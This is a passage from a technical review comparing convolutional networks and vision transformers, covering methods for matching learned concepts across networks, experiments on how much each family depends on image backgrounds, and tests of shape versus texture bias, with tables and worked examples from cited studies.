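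The VCC groups features around centroids, which works best if each concept forms a compact ball. Vielhaben and colleagues allow a concept to have any shape, such as a long curved band. They compress the features with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then look for dense regions. To compare two networks, they check every pair of image patches. A pair counts as a match if both networks place the two patches in the same concept or both place them in different ones. Ten patches make 45 pairs, so 36 matches would give an alignment of 0.8. Their full measure also allows a patch to belong partly to several concepts.

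The four ViTs differ less in their early layers than in their late ones. At the sixth of twelve blocks, concepts are mostly structures, shapes and object parts, and all four networks organise them about equally well. At the eleventh, related concepts, such as those for dogs, are close together in CLIP, DINO and MAE, but much less so in the supervised ViT. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that training on labels may push similar classes apart so that the network doesn't confuse them.

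The supervised ViT also changes abruptly between its ninth and tenth blocks, as concepts begin to separate into classes. According to Vielhaben and colleagues, earlier research found the same change in ResNets. The other three ViTs change more gradually. In this respect, the supervised ViT is more like a ResNet than like ViTs with the same architecture, which suggests that the abrupt change comes from training on labels.

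The claim about organisation is less certain, because Vielhaben and colleagues judged it mainly by looking at maps of the concepts. UMAP distorted the supervised ViT's features much more from the eighth block onwards, and repeated runs on these layers gave less consistent concepts. Some of the disorder on the ViT's map could come from this distortion.

We can also learn little about backgrounds from their maps. The researchers took one region from each photograph, favouring the centre, where the labelled object is likely to be. They coloured each concept according to the labels of its photographs, so a patch of grass under a dog counts as a dog. They acknowledge this problem with the colours.

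Still, the four differ enough that one ViT can't represent all transformers. A fair comparison would vary architecture and training separately. Researchers have already trained both ResNet50s and ViTs with labels, with CLIP and with DINO, so this comparison could use existing networks. If the two architectures differed in the same way under all three kinds of training, architecture would be a much more likely cause of the difference.

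### Matching concepts between networks

Early comparisons between ResNets and ViTs reduced the similarity of two layers to a single number. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used centred kernel alignment, which is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The highest ViT layers didn't resemble any ResNet layers, but the score doesn't show which concepts cause this difference. Two layers could also get a low score if they had the same concepts at very different strengths.

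*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for individual channels in different networks that respond at the same places in the same images. It compared three versions of ResNet50 (supervised, DINO and CLIP) with two ViTs (DINO and MAE). The researchers made 1,600 pictures with an image generator and matched each network's channels with the generator's. Two channels counted as a match if each was among the five most strongly correlated with the other. A concept counted as shared if a channel in the generator had a match in every network.

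This typically produced around fifty shared concepts. For the class "tench", a fish often shown in an angler's hands, they included the fish and the angler's head, hand and shirt. The angler is background because the label names only the fish. Both kinds of network therefore share background concepts as well as object concepts.

The search counts a concept only if it appears within a single channel in every network and in the generator. It therefore misses concepts that one network spreads over several channels and concepts that only one network has, so the total of fifty doesn't measure how similar the networks are. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the idea to models of different sizes, but its vision examples match transformers only with other transformers.

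Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train one dictionary of concepts for several networks at once. An encoder for network $i$ turns its features $A^{(i)}$ into a code $Z$ with only a few active entries, and a decoder for each network $j$ tries to reconstruct that network's features from the same code:

$$Z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big),\qquad \hat A^{(j)}=Z\,D^{(j)}.$$

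Here $W^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$ are learned, TopK keeps only the largest entries, and $D^{(j)}$ is network $j$'s version of the dictionary. If entry 12 stands for "wheel" in one network, it has to stand for "wheel" in all of them. In this study, concepts shared by all the networks tended to be more important, and some of them separated foreground from background. DINOv2 also had some features of its own. But all three networks were transformers. It should be possible to add a ResNet50, since each network has its own encoder and decoder.

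The most direct comparison of a CNN with a ViT comes from Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They cut evenly spaced crops from photographs of one class, enlarged each to full size and passed it through the network. They then approximated the features $A$ of the penultimate layer as a product

$$A\approx UW$$

in which each of the ten rows of $W$ is a concept and $U$ gives the strength of each concept in each crop. To check whether a second network also had a concept, they tried to predict its strengths from the second network's features with a linear regression that favours using few of them. The similarity is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

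They first tested this on a concept they had planted. They trained one ResNet-18 on bird photographs in which a pink square often marked one species, and another on photographs in which the square appeared at random. The first network formed a concept for the square, and that concept's similarity to the second network was almost zero. The similarity of other concepts didn't drop.

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared ResNet50 with ViT-S, a small ViT of roughly equal accuracy. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, which is a moderate match, since a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation. A few concepts were important to one network but hard to predict from the other. When the researchers replaced a concept's strengths with those predicted from the other network, the classifications changed more if the concept was important and poorly predicted. These differences between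 the networks' concepts can therefore affect how a network classifies images.

Their example of an unshared concept comes from the class "barbell". ResNet50 had a concept for hands or arms lifting a barbell, often with a squat rack in view. The prediction from ViT-S was too high for crops of weight plates and too low for crops with people, hands and racks. Most of what the prediction missed lies outside the barbell, so ResNet50 seems to have a background concept here that ViT-S lacks. This agrees with Kowal and colleagues' tow truck comparison, but this example also covers only one class, chosen as an illustration.

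Kondapaneni and colleagues also found important unshared concepts when they compared ResNet-18 with ResNet50 and ViT-S with a larger ViT. Unshared concepts between ResNet50 and ViT-S therefore suggest a difference between architectures only if they are more numerous than in those comparisons or of a different kind. In their main text, they plot the similarities but don't count the shared concepts or sort the unshared ones into object and background. Their method also assigns ten concepts per class to every network, so it can't test whether convolutional networks or vision transformers have more concepts.

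### A method that works on ResNets but not on a ViT

All these comparisons assume that a method measures the same thing in both kinds of network. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, report a case in which it doesn't. Their method starts with names instead of clusters. A language model suggests 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To locate each phrase, they draw a small red circle at one grid position after another and measure how well CLIP matches the marked picture to the phrase. These ratings form a matrix $S$ with one row per position and one column per phrase. They then look for a non-negative matrix $W$ such that

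$$\bar A\approx SW^{T}$$

where $\bar A$ contains the network's features at each position. Each column of $W$ is a direction in these features that belongs to one phrase.

They test the concepts in three ways. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of photographs that keep their predicted class when the approximation replaces the real features. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as they add the most important concepts, and deletion how much it suffers as they remove them. High values are better on all three:

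| Network | Reconstruction accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| ResNet152 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.946 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Akash and colleagues warn that the ViT's deletion score of 0.02 isn't comparable with the scores for CNNs, so the low score alone doesn't show that the ViT hardly uses these concepts. They changed the patch tokens before the last block but not the class token, which the ViT uses to classify the image. By then, the class token has collected information from the patches in eleven blocks, so removing "crane" from the patches doesn't remove it from the class token. In a ResNet, removing a concept from the last grid does remove its effect on the answer.

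The same problem may affect the two high scores, which Akash and colleagues take as a sign that the method reconstructs the ViT's features well. If the class token alone preserves the prediction, both scores would be high even with poor concepts. Akash and colleagues could check this by removing all the patch features and measuring how often the prediction stays the same.

The maps of where each concept lies are another reason for doubt. In the CNNs, named concepts usually match the right part of the object, but in the ViT they spread over large areas and often follow the object's outline or fall on the background. For example, "large ears" covers an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" highlights the rock and water around a crocodile. The ViT's maps are more accurate for some concepts defined by colour or texture, such as the "yellow peel" of a banana.

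These examples come from only four classes, and "cold blooded" doesn't correspond to an obvious part of any picture. The contrast between CNNs and transformers is clear on ImageNet photographs, but a CNN's concepts can also miss the object. When Akash and colleagues applied the method to a ConvNeXt that classifies skin lesions, most concepts fell on the lesion's border or the surrounding skin, and the deletion score was only 0.418.

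The deletion result matters for the final edge weights of ViT-b because Kowal and colleagues also probed patch features one block before the end. Edge weights don't measure the size of an effect, so a concept in ViT-b could have a weight of 0.95 even if removing it would hardly change the answer. In ResNet50, the same weight belongs to features that fully determine the answer. Swin would be better to compare with a CNN in such a test because it averages its last grid, as most CNNs do, so deletion would mean the same thing in both.

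The maps raise a different problem, because the VCC locates concepts using the grid of patch features. If a token over the road contains information about the truck, a region on the road may represent the truck. This can happen in both kinds of network, since late CNN features also receive information from a large part of the image, but the maps suggest that it is worse in the ViT. The crops that Kondapaneni and colleagues use avoid the problem, because a crop that contains only road has no information about the truck. With masks marking the labelled objects, researchers could sort the crops behind each concept into object and background, and count both kinds in a ResNet and a ViT without relying on token positions.

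## Does either kind of network depend more on the background?

Experiments that change the background give mixed results on whether CNNs depend on it more than vision transformers do. Several transformers are more robust to background changes than CNNs of similar size, but CNNs can be more robust when the transformers have less pretraining data. These experiments are necessary because finding a concept inside a network doesn't show how much the network's answer depends on that concept. For example, ResNet50 may have a road concept strongly linked to "tow truck" and still recognise a tow truck when the road is replaced with a beach.

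Researchers remove the background from images, swap it for another, or add noise to only the object or only the background. They also train networks on images whose background usually matches the label, and test them on images where it doesn't.

### Removing and swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test called ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs, with 450 test images in each of nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions.

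A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones, so its background gap was 6.0 percentage points. The drop from the original photographs to those with random backgrounds was 19.9 points, but 13.9 of those were lost even with backgrounds from the same class. Rough edges and other traces of editing may cause much of that 13.9-point loss, so a study that compares only original and swapped photographs can greatly overstate the effect of the background.

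Xiao and colleagues tested only CNNs, and the gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points across five networks trained on ImageNet. A ResNet50 they trained on just the nine broad classes had a gap of 14.3 points, more than twice that of the standard ResNet50. The architecture was the same, so the difference must come from training, but neither finer classes nor larger datasets explained much of it.

They also found that more accurate networks tended to recognise more images from the background alone, yet were misled less by a wrong background. So a network can have good background concepts without depending on them when the object is visible.

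Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) included transformers in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. They built a dataset, RIVAL10, of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with every object outlined. To compare the networks fairly, they froze each one's weights and trained a new linear layer for the ten classes. Each network then classified more than 90% of the test photographs correctly.

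When Moayeri and colleagues turned the backgrounds grey, the transformers did well. The largest losses were in ResNets trained in two unusual ways: adversarially, on images altered to fool the network, and with SimCLR, which learns without labels. When they then trained new linear layers on the photographs with grey backgrounds, only the transformers' features gave high accuracy. This suggests that transformers preserve information about the object well when its surroundings are missing. The result may also reflect how transformers handle large grey areas, since Swin needed fewer patches than ResNet50 in the grey version of the occlusion test.

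A much larger comparison, *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026), found a similar effect in both families. Placing objects on black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points in its representative networks, which included ViTs and two CNNs, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B3. The study also removed the objects and filled the holes with plausible scenery. The same networks still gave the right label for 13.3% of these pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

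Of their 35 networks, the transformer BEiT and the CNN ConvNeXt did best on backgrounds alone, and the older CNNs did less well. We would expect the opposite if older CNNs simply had more background information. But Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on backgrounds rises with overall accuracy, so a fair comparison would need networks that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

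To compare the two regions directly, Moayeri and colleagues added random noise to the pixels of either the object or the background. They used seven noise levels, with ten trials per photograph for each level and region. If $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background and $a_{fg}$ the accuracy with noise on the object, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_{bg}+a_{fg}}{2}.$$

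The score is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest difference between the two accuracies that a network with the same average accuracy could have. For example, accuracies of 80% with background noise and 60% with object noise average 70%, so the largest possible difference is 0.6 and the score is $0.2/0.6\approx0.33$.

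The amount of noise affects which family appears to depend more on the background. At low noise levels, transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets, meaning they were relatively more sensitive to the background. As the noise increased, the transformers' scores rose, while the ResNets' scores stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the transformers' scores rose because they can shift their attention away from a corrupted region.

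The normalisation adds to the uncertainty at low noise levels. Accuracies of 99% and 97% give a score of $0.02/0.04=0.5$, higher than in the example above, even though the conditions differ by only two photographs in a hundred. Transformers were generally more robust to noise, so their scores at low noise levels may depend on only a few photographs.

Network size doesn't seem to explain the results. Moayeri and colleagues included a network with about 23 million weights in nearly every group, and comparing only these networks showed the same trends. Training mattered more. DeiT had much lower scores than ViT, although the two share an architecture. The ViTs were trained on both ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and the usual 1,000-class ImageNet-1k, while the DeiTs were trained only on ImageNet-1k, with heavy data augmentation. CLIP training lowered the scores in both families,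 and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of all.

Dependence on the background also differed greatly between classes. In several networks, background noise often harmed ship recognition more than noise on the ship itself. Heatmaps of the regions that mattered showed water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. An average over ten classes can therefore hide strong dependence on the background in a few of them.

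Adding noise to the background is also an imperfect test of which evidence a network uses. The noise leaves much of the background recognisable and doesn't supply evidence for another class. Because late features combine information from a large part of the image, noise around a ship can also disturb the features of the ship. A drop in accuracy may come from this disturbance rather than from the loss of the water as a cue.

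### Birds on the wrong background

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. The network has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The training set deliberately places most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, so the background usually indicates the answer. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

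Ghosal and colleagues took pretrained networks and trained them further on this dataset. They compared ViT and DeiT with BiT, a family of modified ResNets. The table shows the networks closest in size, with 21.8 million weights in each transformer and 23.5 million in each CNN. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. The last column gives the share of correct answers that stay correct after a background swap.

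| Network | Pretraining | Average accuracy | Worst group | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Same answer after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet-21k | 96.3% | 85.5% | 10.8 points | 11.2% | 93.3% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 (CNN) | ImageNet-21k | 92.1% | 75.1% | 17.0 points | 18.5% | 88.9% |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet-1k | 84.5% | 46.7% | 37.8 points | 44.7% | 74.3% |
| BiT-S-R50x1 (CNN) | ImageNet-1k | 86.3% | 63.5% | 22.8 points | 26.4% | 78.7% |

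ViT-S's accuracy falls from 96.3% on average to 85.5% on the worst group, a drop of 10.8 points, or 11.2% of the average. The CNN with the same pretraining data loses 17.0 points, or 18.5%. However, these figures compare groups of different birds, and the average already includes birds on the wrong background.

The last column compares the same bird on both backgrounds, so it comes closer to changing only the background. Out of 1,000 birds that ViT-S classifies correctly, it still gets 933 right when the background changes from water to land or the reverse. The corresponding number for the CNN is 889. Accuracy on these birds before the swap is 100% by definition, so the absolute and relative drops are equal, at 6.7% for ViT-S and 11.1% for the CNN.

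The scores may be somewhat too high, because the pairs probably include birds that the networks had seen in training. Ghosal and colleagues used 11,788 pairs, which is also the number of photographs in the bird dataset that Waterbirds takes its cut-outs from.

With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the order reverses, with DeiT-S keeping 743 of 1,000 correct answers and the CNN keeping 787. In its worst group, DeiT-S is right 46.7% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. It seems to have learned a rule close to "water means waterbird", which is wrong for many of these birds.

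More pretraining data helped both families. In the worst group, the transformer's accuracy was 38.8 points higher with ImageNet-21k, and the CNN's was 11.6 points higher. Some of the transformer's gain may come from augmentation, which also differs between DeiT and ViT.

Size also mattered for transformers. The smallest ViT, with 5.6 million weights, reached 71.7% accuracy in its worst group, lower than any of the CNNs also pretrained on ImageNet-21k. But the largest ViT, with 86.1 million weights, reached 89.3%, while a CNN with 211 million reached 80.5%, so the larger ViTs' advantage over CNNs doesn't come from having more weights.

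Ghosal and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to attention across the whole image, because restricting it to nearby patches made the ViTs much less robust. But DeiT-S also has attention across the whole image, so this can't be sufficient by itself. Waterbirds also tests how readily a network learns a misleading shortcut from a small, biased dataset, which is narrower than the use of backgrounds in ordinary classification. ImageNet's backgrounds are less closely tied to its labels.

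### Training with recombined photographs

Augmentation could make a network more or less dependent on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that DeiT's heavy augmentation made it more sensitive to them. DeiT's augmentation includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. If the rectangle shows only the road from a tow truck photograph, the mixed label still includes "tow truck", so training rewards the network for using the road to predict it. But CutMix also shows parts of objects in unfamiliar surroundings, which could make a network less dependent on the usual ones.

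*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) separates objects from their backgrounds more carefully, using one network to find the object and another to fill the hole it leaves. When an object has several possible outlines, six classifiers help choose one whose cut-out strongly suggests the label and whose filled background doesn't. During training, each object is pasted onto a new background at a random position and a changed size. The label is always that of the pasted object, so a background from a random class no longer helps to predict it.

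ForAug's effect on ordinary ImageNet accuracy depended heavily on the rest of the training. It raised a ViT-S from 71.9% to 75.7% when the other augmentation was basic, and from 79.1% to 81.4% when it was moderate. With DeiT's full recipe, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 80.0%. ResNet50 gained 0.5 points and the smallest Swin gained 1.8, but that 1.3-point difference is much smaller than the 3.9-point spread for ViT-S alone.

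ForAug also varies the object's position and size, so these gains don't directly measure dependence on the background. Nauen and colleagues tested that dependence separately by swapping backgrounds, and found that training with ForAug reduced it. Accuracy on tests with unfamiliar kinds of images also rose by about 2 to 19 points across ViT, Swin and ResNet networks. Training can therefore change how much both families depend on the background, so a comparison between them needs to use the same augmentation for both.

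### Backgrounds at different distances from the object

Most swap tests only distinguish suitable backgrounds from unsuitable ones. Bersch and colleagues instead measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. To do this, they defined a distance between classes. Each class has a list of weights in a network's final linear layer, so they compared the lists for each pair of classes in ten networks and averaged the results. Two kinds of bird are much closer together than a bird and a television. The distance between an object and a background is the distance between the object's class and the class of the photograph the background came from.

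They pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 backgrounds to make 953,862 pictures. In all 35 networks, average accuracy fell as the distance grew, dropping by 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant backgrounds, with a mean drop of 14.5.

Bersch and colleagues also ranked the pictures by distances taken from single networks. For the networks below, the fall is an average over distances defined by other networks:

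| Network | Type | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CNN | 10.5 |
| ResNet101 | CNN | 10.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | CNN | 11.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 14.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 8.8 |

The CNNs fall between the better and worse transformers. ViT-S is close to ResNet50 in size but loses almost four points more, while ViT-B/16 loses almost two points less than ResNet50. ViT-B/32 differs from ViT-B/16 mainly in having larger patches, and it loses 5.2 points more. Moayeri and colleagues also found that larger patches made ViTs relatively more sensitive to background noise. Patch size may therefore matter as much as the choice between convolution and attention.

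Another comparison by Bersch and colleagues is less favourable to CNNs. Six ResNets and EfficientNets whose weights had not helped to define the average distance lost 17.2 points on average, while 21 networks from other families lost 13.3. The 21 include thirteen transformers but also eight CNNs, six of them ConvNeXts, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from architecture. The networks also differ in training data, because Bersch and colleagues used ready-made models without retraining them.

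Part of the fall occurs because some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others. After allowing for this, the mean fall was 9.9 points. The result also depends on how distance is defined. When distance was based on the similarity of photographs or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of classes, accuracy first fell and then rose as distance increased. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to increase with distance. Natural scenes mostly interfered with recognition, while streets, rooms and other human surroundings more often helped it. A different selection of backgrounds could therefore change the outcome of a comparison between two networks.

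### Object information in background features

The pasted pictures also indicate how far information about an object spreads into a ViT's features over the background. The objects covered about 10% of the picture on average, or 20 of the 196 patches. Bersch and colleagues applied ViT-B/16's final linear layer to every patch token to see which class it favoured. In the clearest correct classifications, tokens favouring the object's class or a similar one had spread over most of the grid by the last block, so with objects this small, many of those tokens must have been over the background.

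In some misclassified images, many patch tokens predicted the right class. Bersch and colleagues suggest that the network had found the object but failed to combine the evidence in its class token. However, the class token cannot use evidence that appears in the patch tokens only in the last block. Similar errors in a ViT that averages its patches support their explanation, but the cause is uncertain.

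*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example in DINOv2, the transformer trained on unlabelled images. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to build a dictionary of 32,000 concepts and described every token with at most about eight of them. They then trained a linear layer to classify ImageNet photographs and measured each concept's importance for a class by multiplying its average strength by its effect on the class score.

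For many classes, the most important concepts included one that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". An Elsewhere concept for rabbits would be active over the grass and the sky but not over the rabbit. The concept disappeared when they masked the object, whereas a concept that simply represented the background would have stayed active. They interpret it as a learned negation, roughly "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here".

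The masking experiment shows that the concept depends on the object, but it doesn't show that the concept represents a negation. The tokens over the grass might just contain the information that the picture includes a rabbit. Fel and colleagues also mention this possibility in the 2026 conference version, where they describe it as evidence spread outside the object. Either way, a map of the concept would show only grass and sky, and someone who saw it would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the scenery.

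This affects how we should interpret the background concepts in a VCC. Masking partly avoids the problem, because an Elsewhere concept should disappear from the road segment once the truck is blacked out. But if the photograph has only two regions, the black area still has the truck's rough outline.

Such traces can help a network classify an image. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds, then tested it on pictures from which a rectangle around the object had been removed. It classified about 23% of them correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing, apparently because the rectangle's size gave a clue to the class. A truck-shaped hole could reveal more than a rectangle does. Filling the hole with road before running the network again would remove most of this clue.

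Fel and colleagues studied only one transformer, so we don't know whether Elsewhere concepts are more common in transformers than in CNNs. The same masking test would work on a ResNet50. If the ResNet50's background concepts stayed active after the object was removed and a ViT's did not, the two networks could have equally many concepts over the background but use the scenery itself to very different degrees.

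### Background information in object concepts

The opposite error is also possible, because a concept named after an object may include the object's usual background, much as Kim and colleagues' "CEO" direction included pinstripes. If most example images for "wheel" show wheels on asphalt, a high TCAV score for "wheel" could come partly from the road.

Blacking out the surroundings, as in the VCC, removes the asphalt from the examples but adds the black area as a new cue. Pasting the same wheels onto many backgrounds would be better, as long as the comparison images had the same mixture of backgrounds and similar traces of editing. If the direction learned from these images gave a much lower score for "tow truck" than the original direction, the original concept probably included some of the road. Running this test on both kinds of network would show whether their object concepts are equally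 free of background.

ResNet50 had more background concepts than MViT for tow trucks. The direct test of whether they matter would be to paste the fifty trucks onto other roads and onto unrelated scenes. Both versions would have the same traces of editing, so the difference in accuracy between them would measure the effect of the road. If ResNet50 lost much more accuracy than MViT on the unrelated scenes, relative to the other roads, its extra background concepts would probably matter for its decisions. Existing results vary a lot with training, so the two networks should have the same pretraining data and augmentation before we attribute such a difference to convolution or attention.

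## Does either kind of network depend more on texture than on shape?

When an object's shape and texture conflict, older CNNs usually classify it by texture, and transformers seem to do so less often. But training affects this at least as much as architecture does, and researchers disagree about what the tests measure. The background experiments can't answer the question, because the object itself has both shape and texture.

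### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Style transfer changes the local patterns of one picture to match those of a second, while roughly keeping the first picture's layout. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for this image, and its top three answers, none of them a cat, had a combined probability of 99.9%.

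The full test has 1,280 such pictures, made from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. They cover 16 categories, including truck, cat and clock. Geirhos and colleagues used only objects and textures that all four of their CNNs had classified correctly on their own. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

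Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures that have the shape of a truck and the texture of something else. It answers "truck" for 20, the texture's category for 60, and neither for the other 20. Its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60) = 25%. If different training made it worse at recognising textures, so that it gave only 5 texture answers but still 20 shape answers, its shape bias would rise to 20/(20 + 5) = 80%, although it would recognise no more trucks than before.

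People gave the shape answer in 95.9% of the cases counted. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet50 and 17.2% for VGG16. All four networks favoured texture, but their figures differ too much for a single value to describe CNNs.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet50 trained on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture was the same, so convolution alone doesn't make a network rely on texture.

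Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs requires little knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet50 in which each feature depends on at most 9×9 pixels, too few to take in the shape of most objects. On ordinary photographs, the right label was among its five most probable answers 70.0% of the time. When they trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet, this fell to 10.0%.

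### Early results on architecture and training

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers More Like Human Vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) and *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) both found a higher shape bias in vision transformers (ViTs) than in CNNs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers for the view that attention across the whole image makes ViTs less dependent on texture.

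Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that data augmentation greatly affects texture bias. Burgert and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that augmentation and the training objective mattered more than architecture. The higher shape bias of ViTs could therefore come from their training.

A network with a low shape bias can still have features that represent shape. It might represent a truck's shape, for example, yet give the texture answer when the two cues conflict. *Shape or Texture* (2021) examined the features inside CNNs, not only their answers, and found that the networks learned most of their shape information in the first few passes through the training data and encoded it largely in their last few layers.

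### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues have three main objections to the cue-conflict test. The texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may depend on either. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage because it covers more of the image. And the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also examines whether the test is reliable.

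Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of 3×3 or 6×6 patches and put the patches back in random order. The patches are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping most edges. They tested networks and twenty people on 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives the accuracy on the changed photographs as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

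| | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet50, plain training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

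The plainly trained ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% after fine shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape, the contours and structure of an object's parts.

This conclusion is based on comparing two changes of unequal strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, where the original photograph scores 1 for both cues, the filter reduces the texture score to about 0.52, while fine shuffling reduces the shape score to 0.18. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a cue completely, and that shuffling may also affect the networks by adding artificial blocks to the picture.

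Shuffling patches can disturb texture features too. A feature that depends on 33×33 pixels fits inside a 37×37-pixel patch in only 5 × 5 of the 37 × 37 possible positions, or about 2%. In the other positions, it combines pieces of two or more patches that weren't adjacent in the original image. So a fall in accuracy after shuffling doesn't prove that the network was using shape.

Comparing different networks on the same change avoids the problem of unequal strength. When texture is reduced, the plain ResNet50 loses about 20% of its accuracy, while ViT, DeiT and Swin lose between 7% and 9%. The plain ResNet50 therefore seems to depend more on fine texture than these transformers do, even though the study's title rejects a texture bias. But this isn't a general difference between CNNs and transformers, because ConvNeXt, which is also a CNN, loses no more than Swin.

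Training accounts for much of the difference between networks after fine shuffling. Modern training raises ResNet50 from 28% to 62%, almost level with ViT at 64%. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT but reaches 73%. DeiT and Swin do better than any CNN that Burgert and colleagues tested, but they have about 87 million weights, three times as many as the ResNet50s and ConvNeXt, so their lead may come from size rather than attention. Some modern augmentation also resembles the test. Burgert and colleagues suggest that Cutout, which blanks out part of a training photograph, might prepare a network for shuffled patches.

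The choice of photographs is another weakness. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose those that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, and added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. This probably helps explain why the plain ResNet50 was the most accurate network on the originals, at 95.4%. We don't know how the selection affects the share of accuracy that each network keeps. Confidently classified photographs may contain several strong cues, so losing one would do less harm, but they may also be unusually well suited to the cues that ResNet50 uses. Repeating the test on randomly selected photographs would show whether this matters.

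### Why the two tests can disagree

A cue-conflict test measures whether a network follows shape or texture when the two indicate different classes, while a suppression test measures how accurately it classifies images when one cue is reduced. For example, suppose that a truck's shape adds 5 to the "truck" logit and its texture adds 6, while all other logits are 0. The network still classifies the truck correctly if either cue is removed, because "truck" still has the highest logit. But if a clock's texture likewise adds 6 to the "clock" logit, the network classifies a picture with a truck's shape and a clock's texture as a clock, by 6 to 5. If it follows texture in every such picture, it has a shape bias of 0, even though it can recognise trucks from their shape alone.

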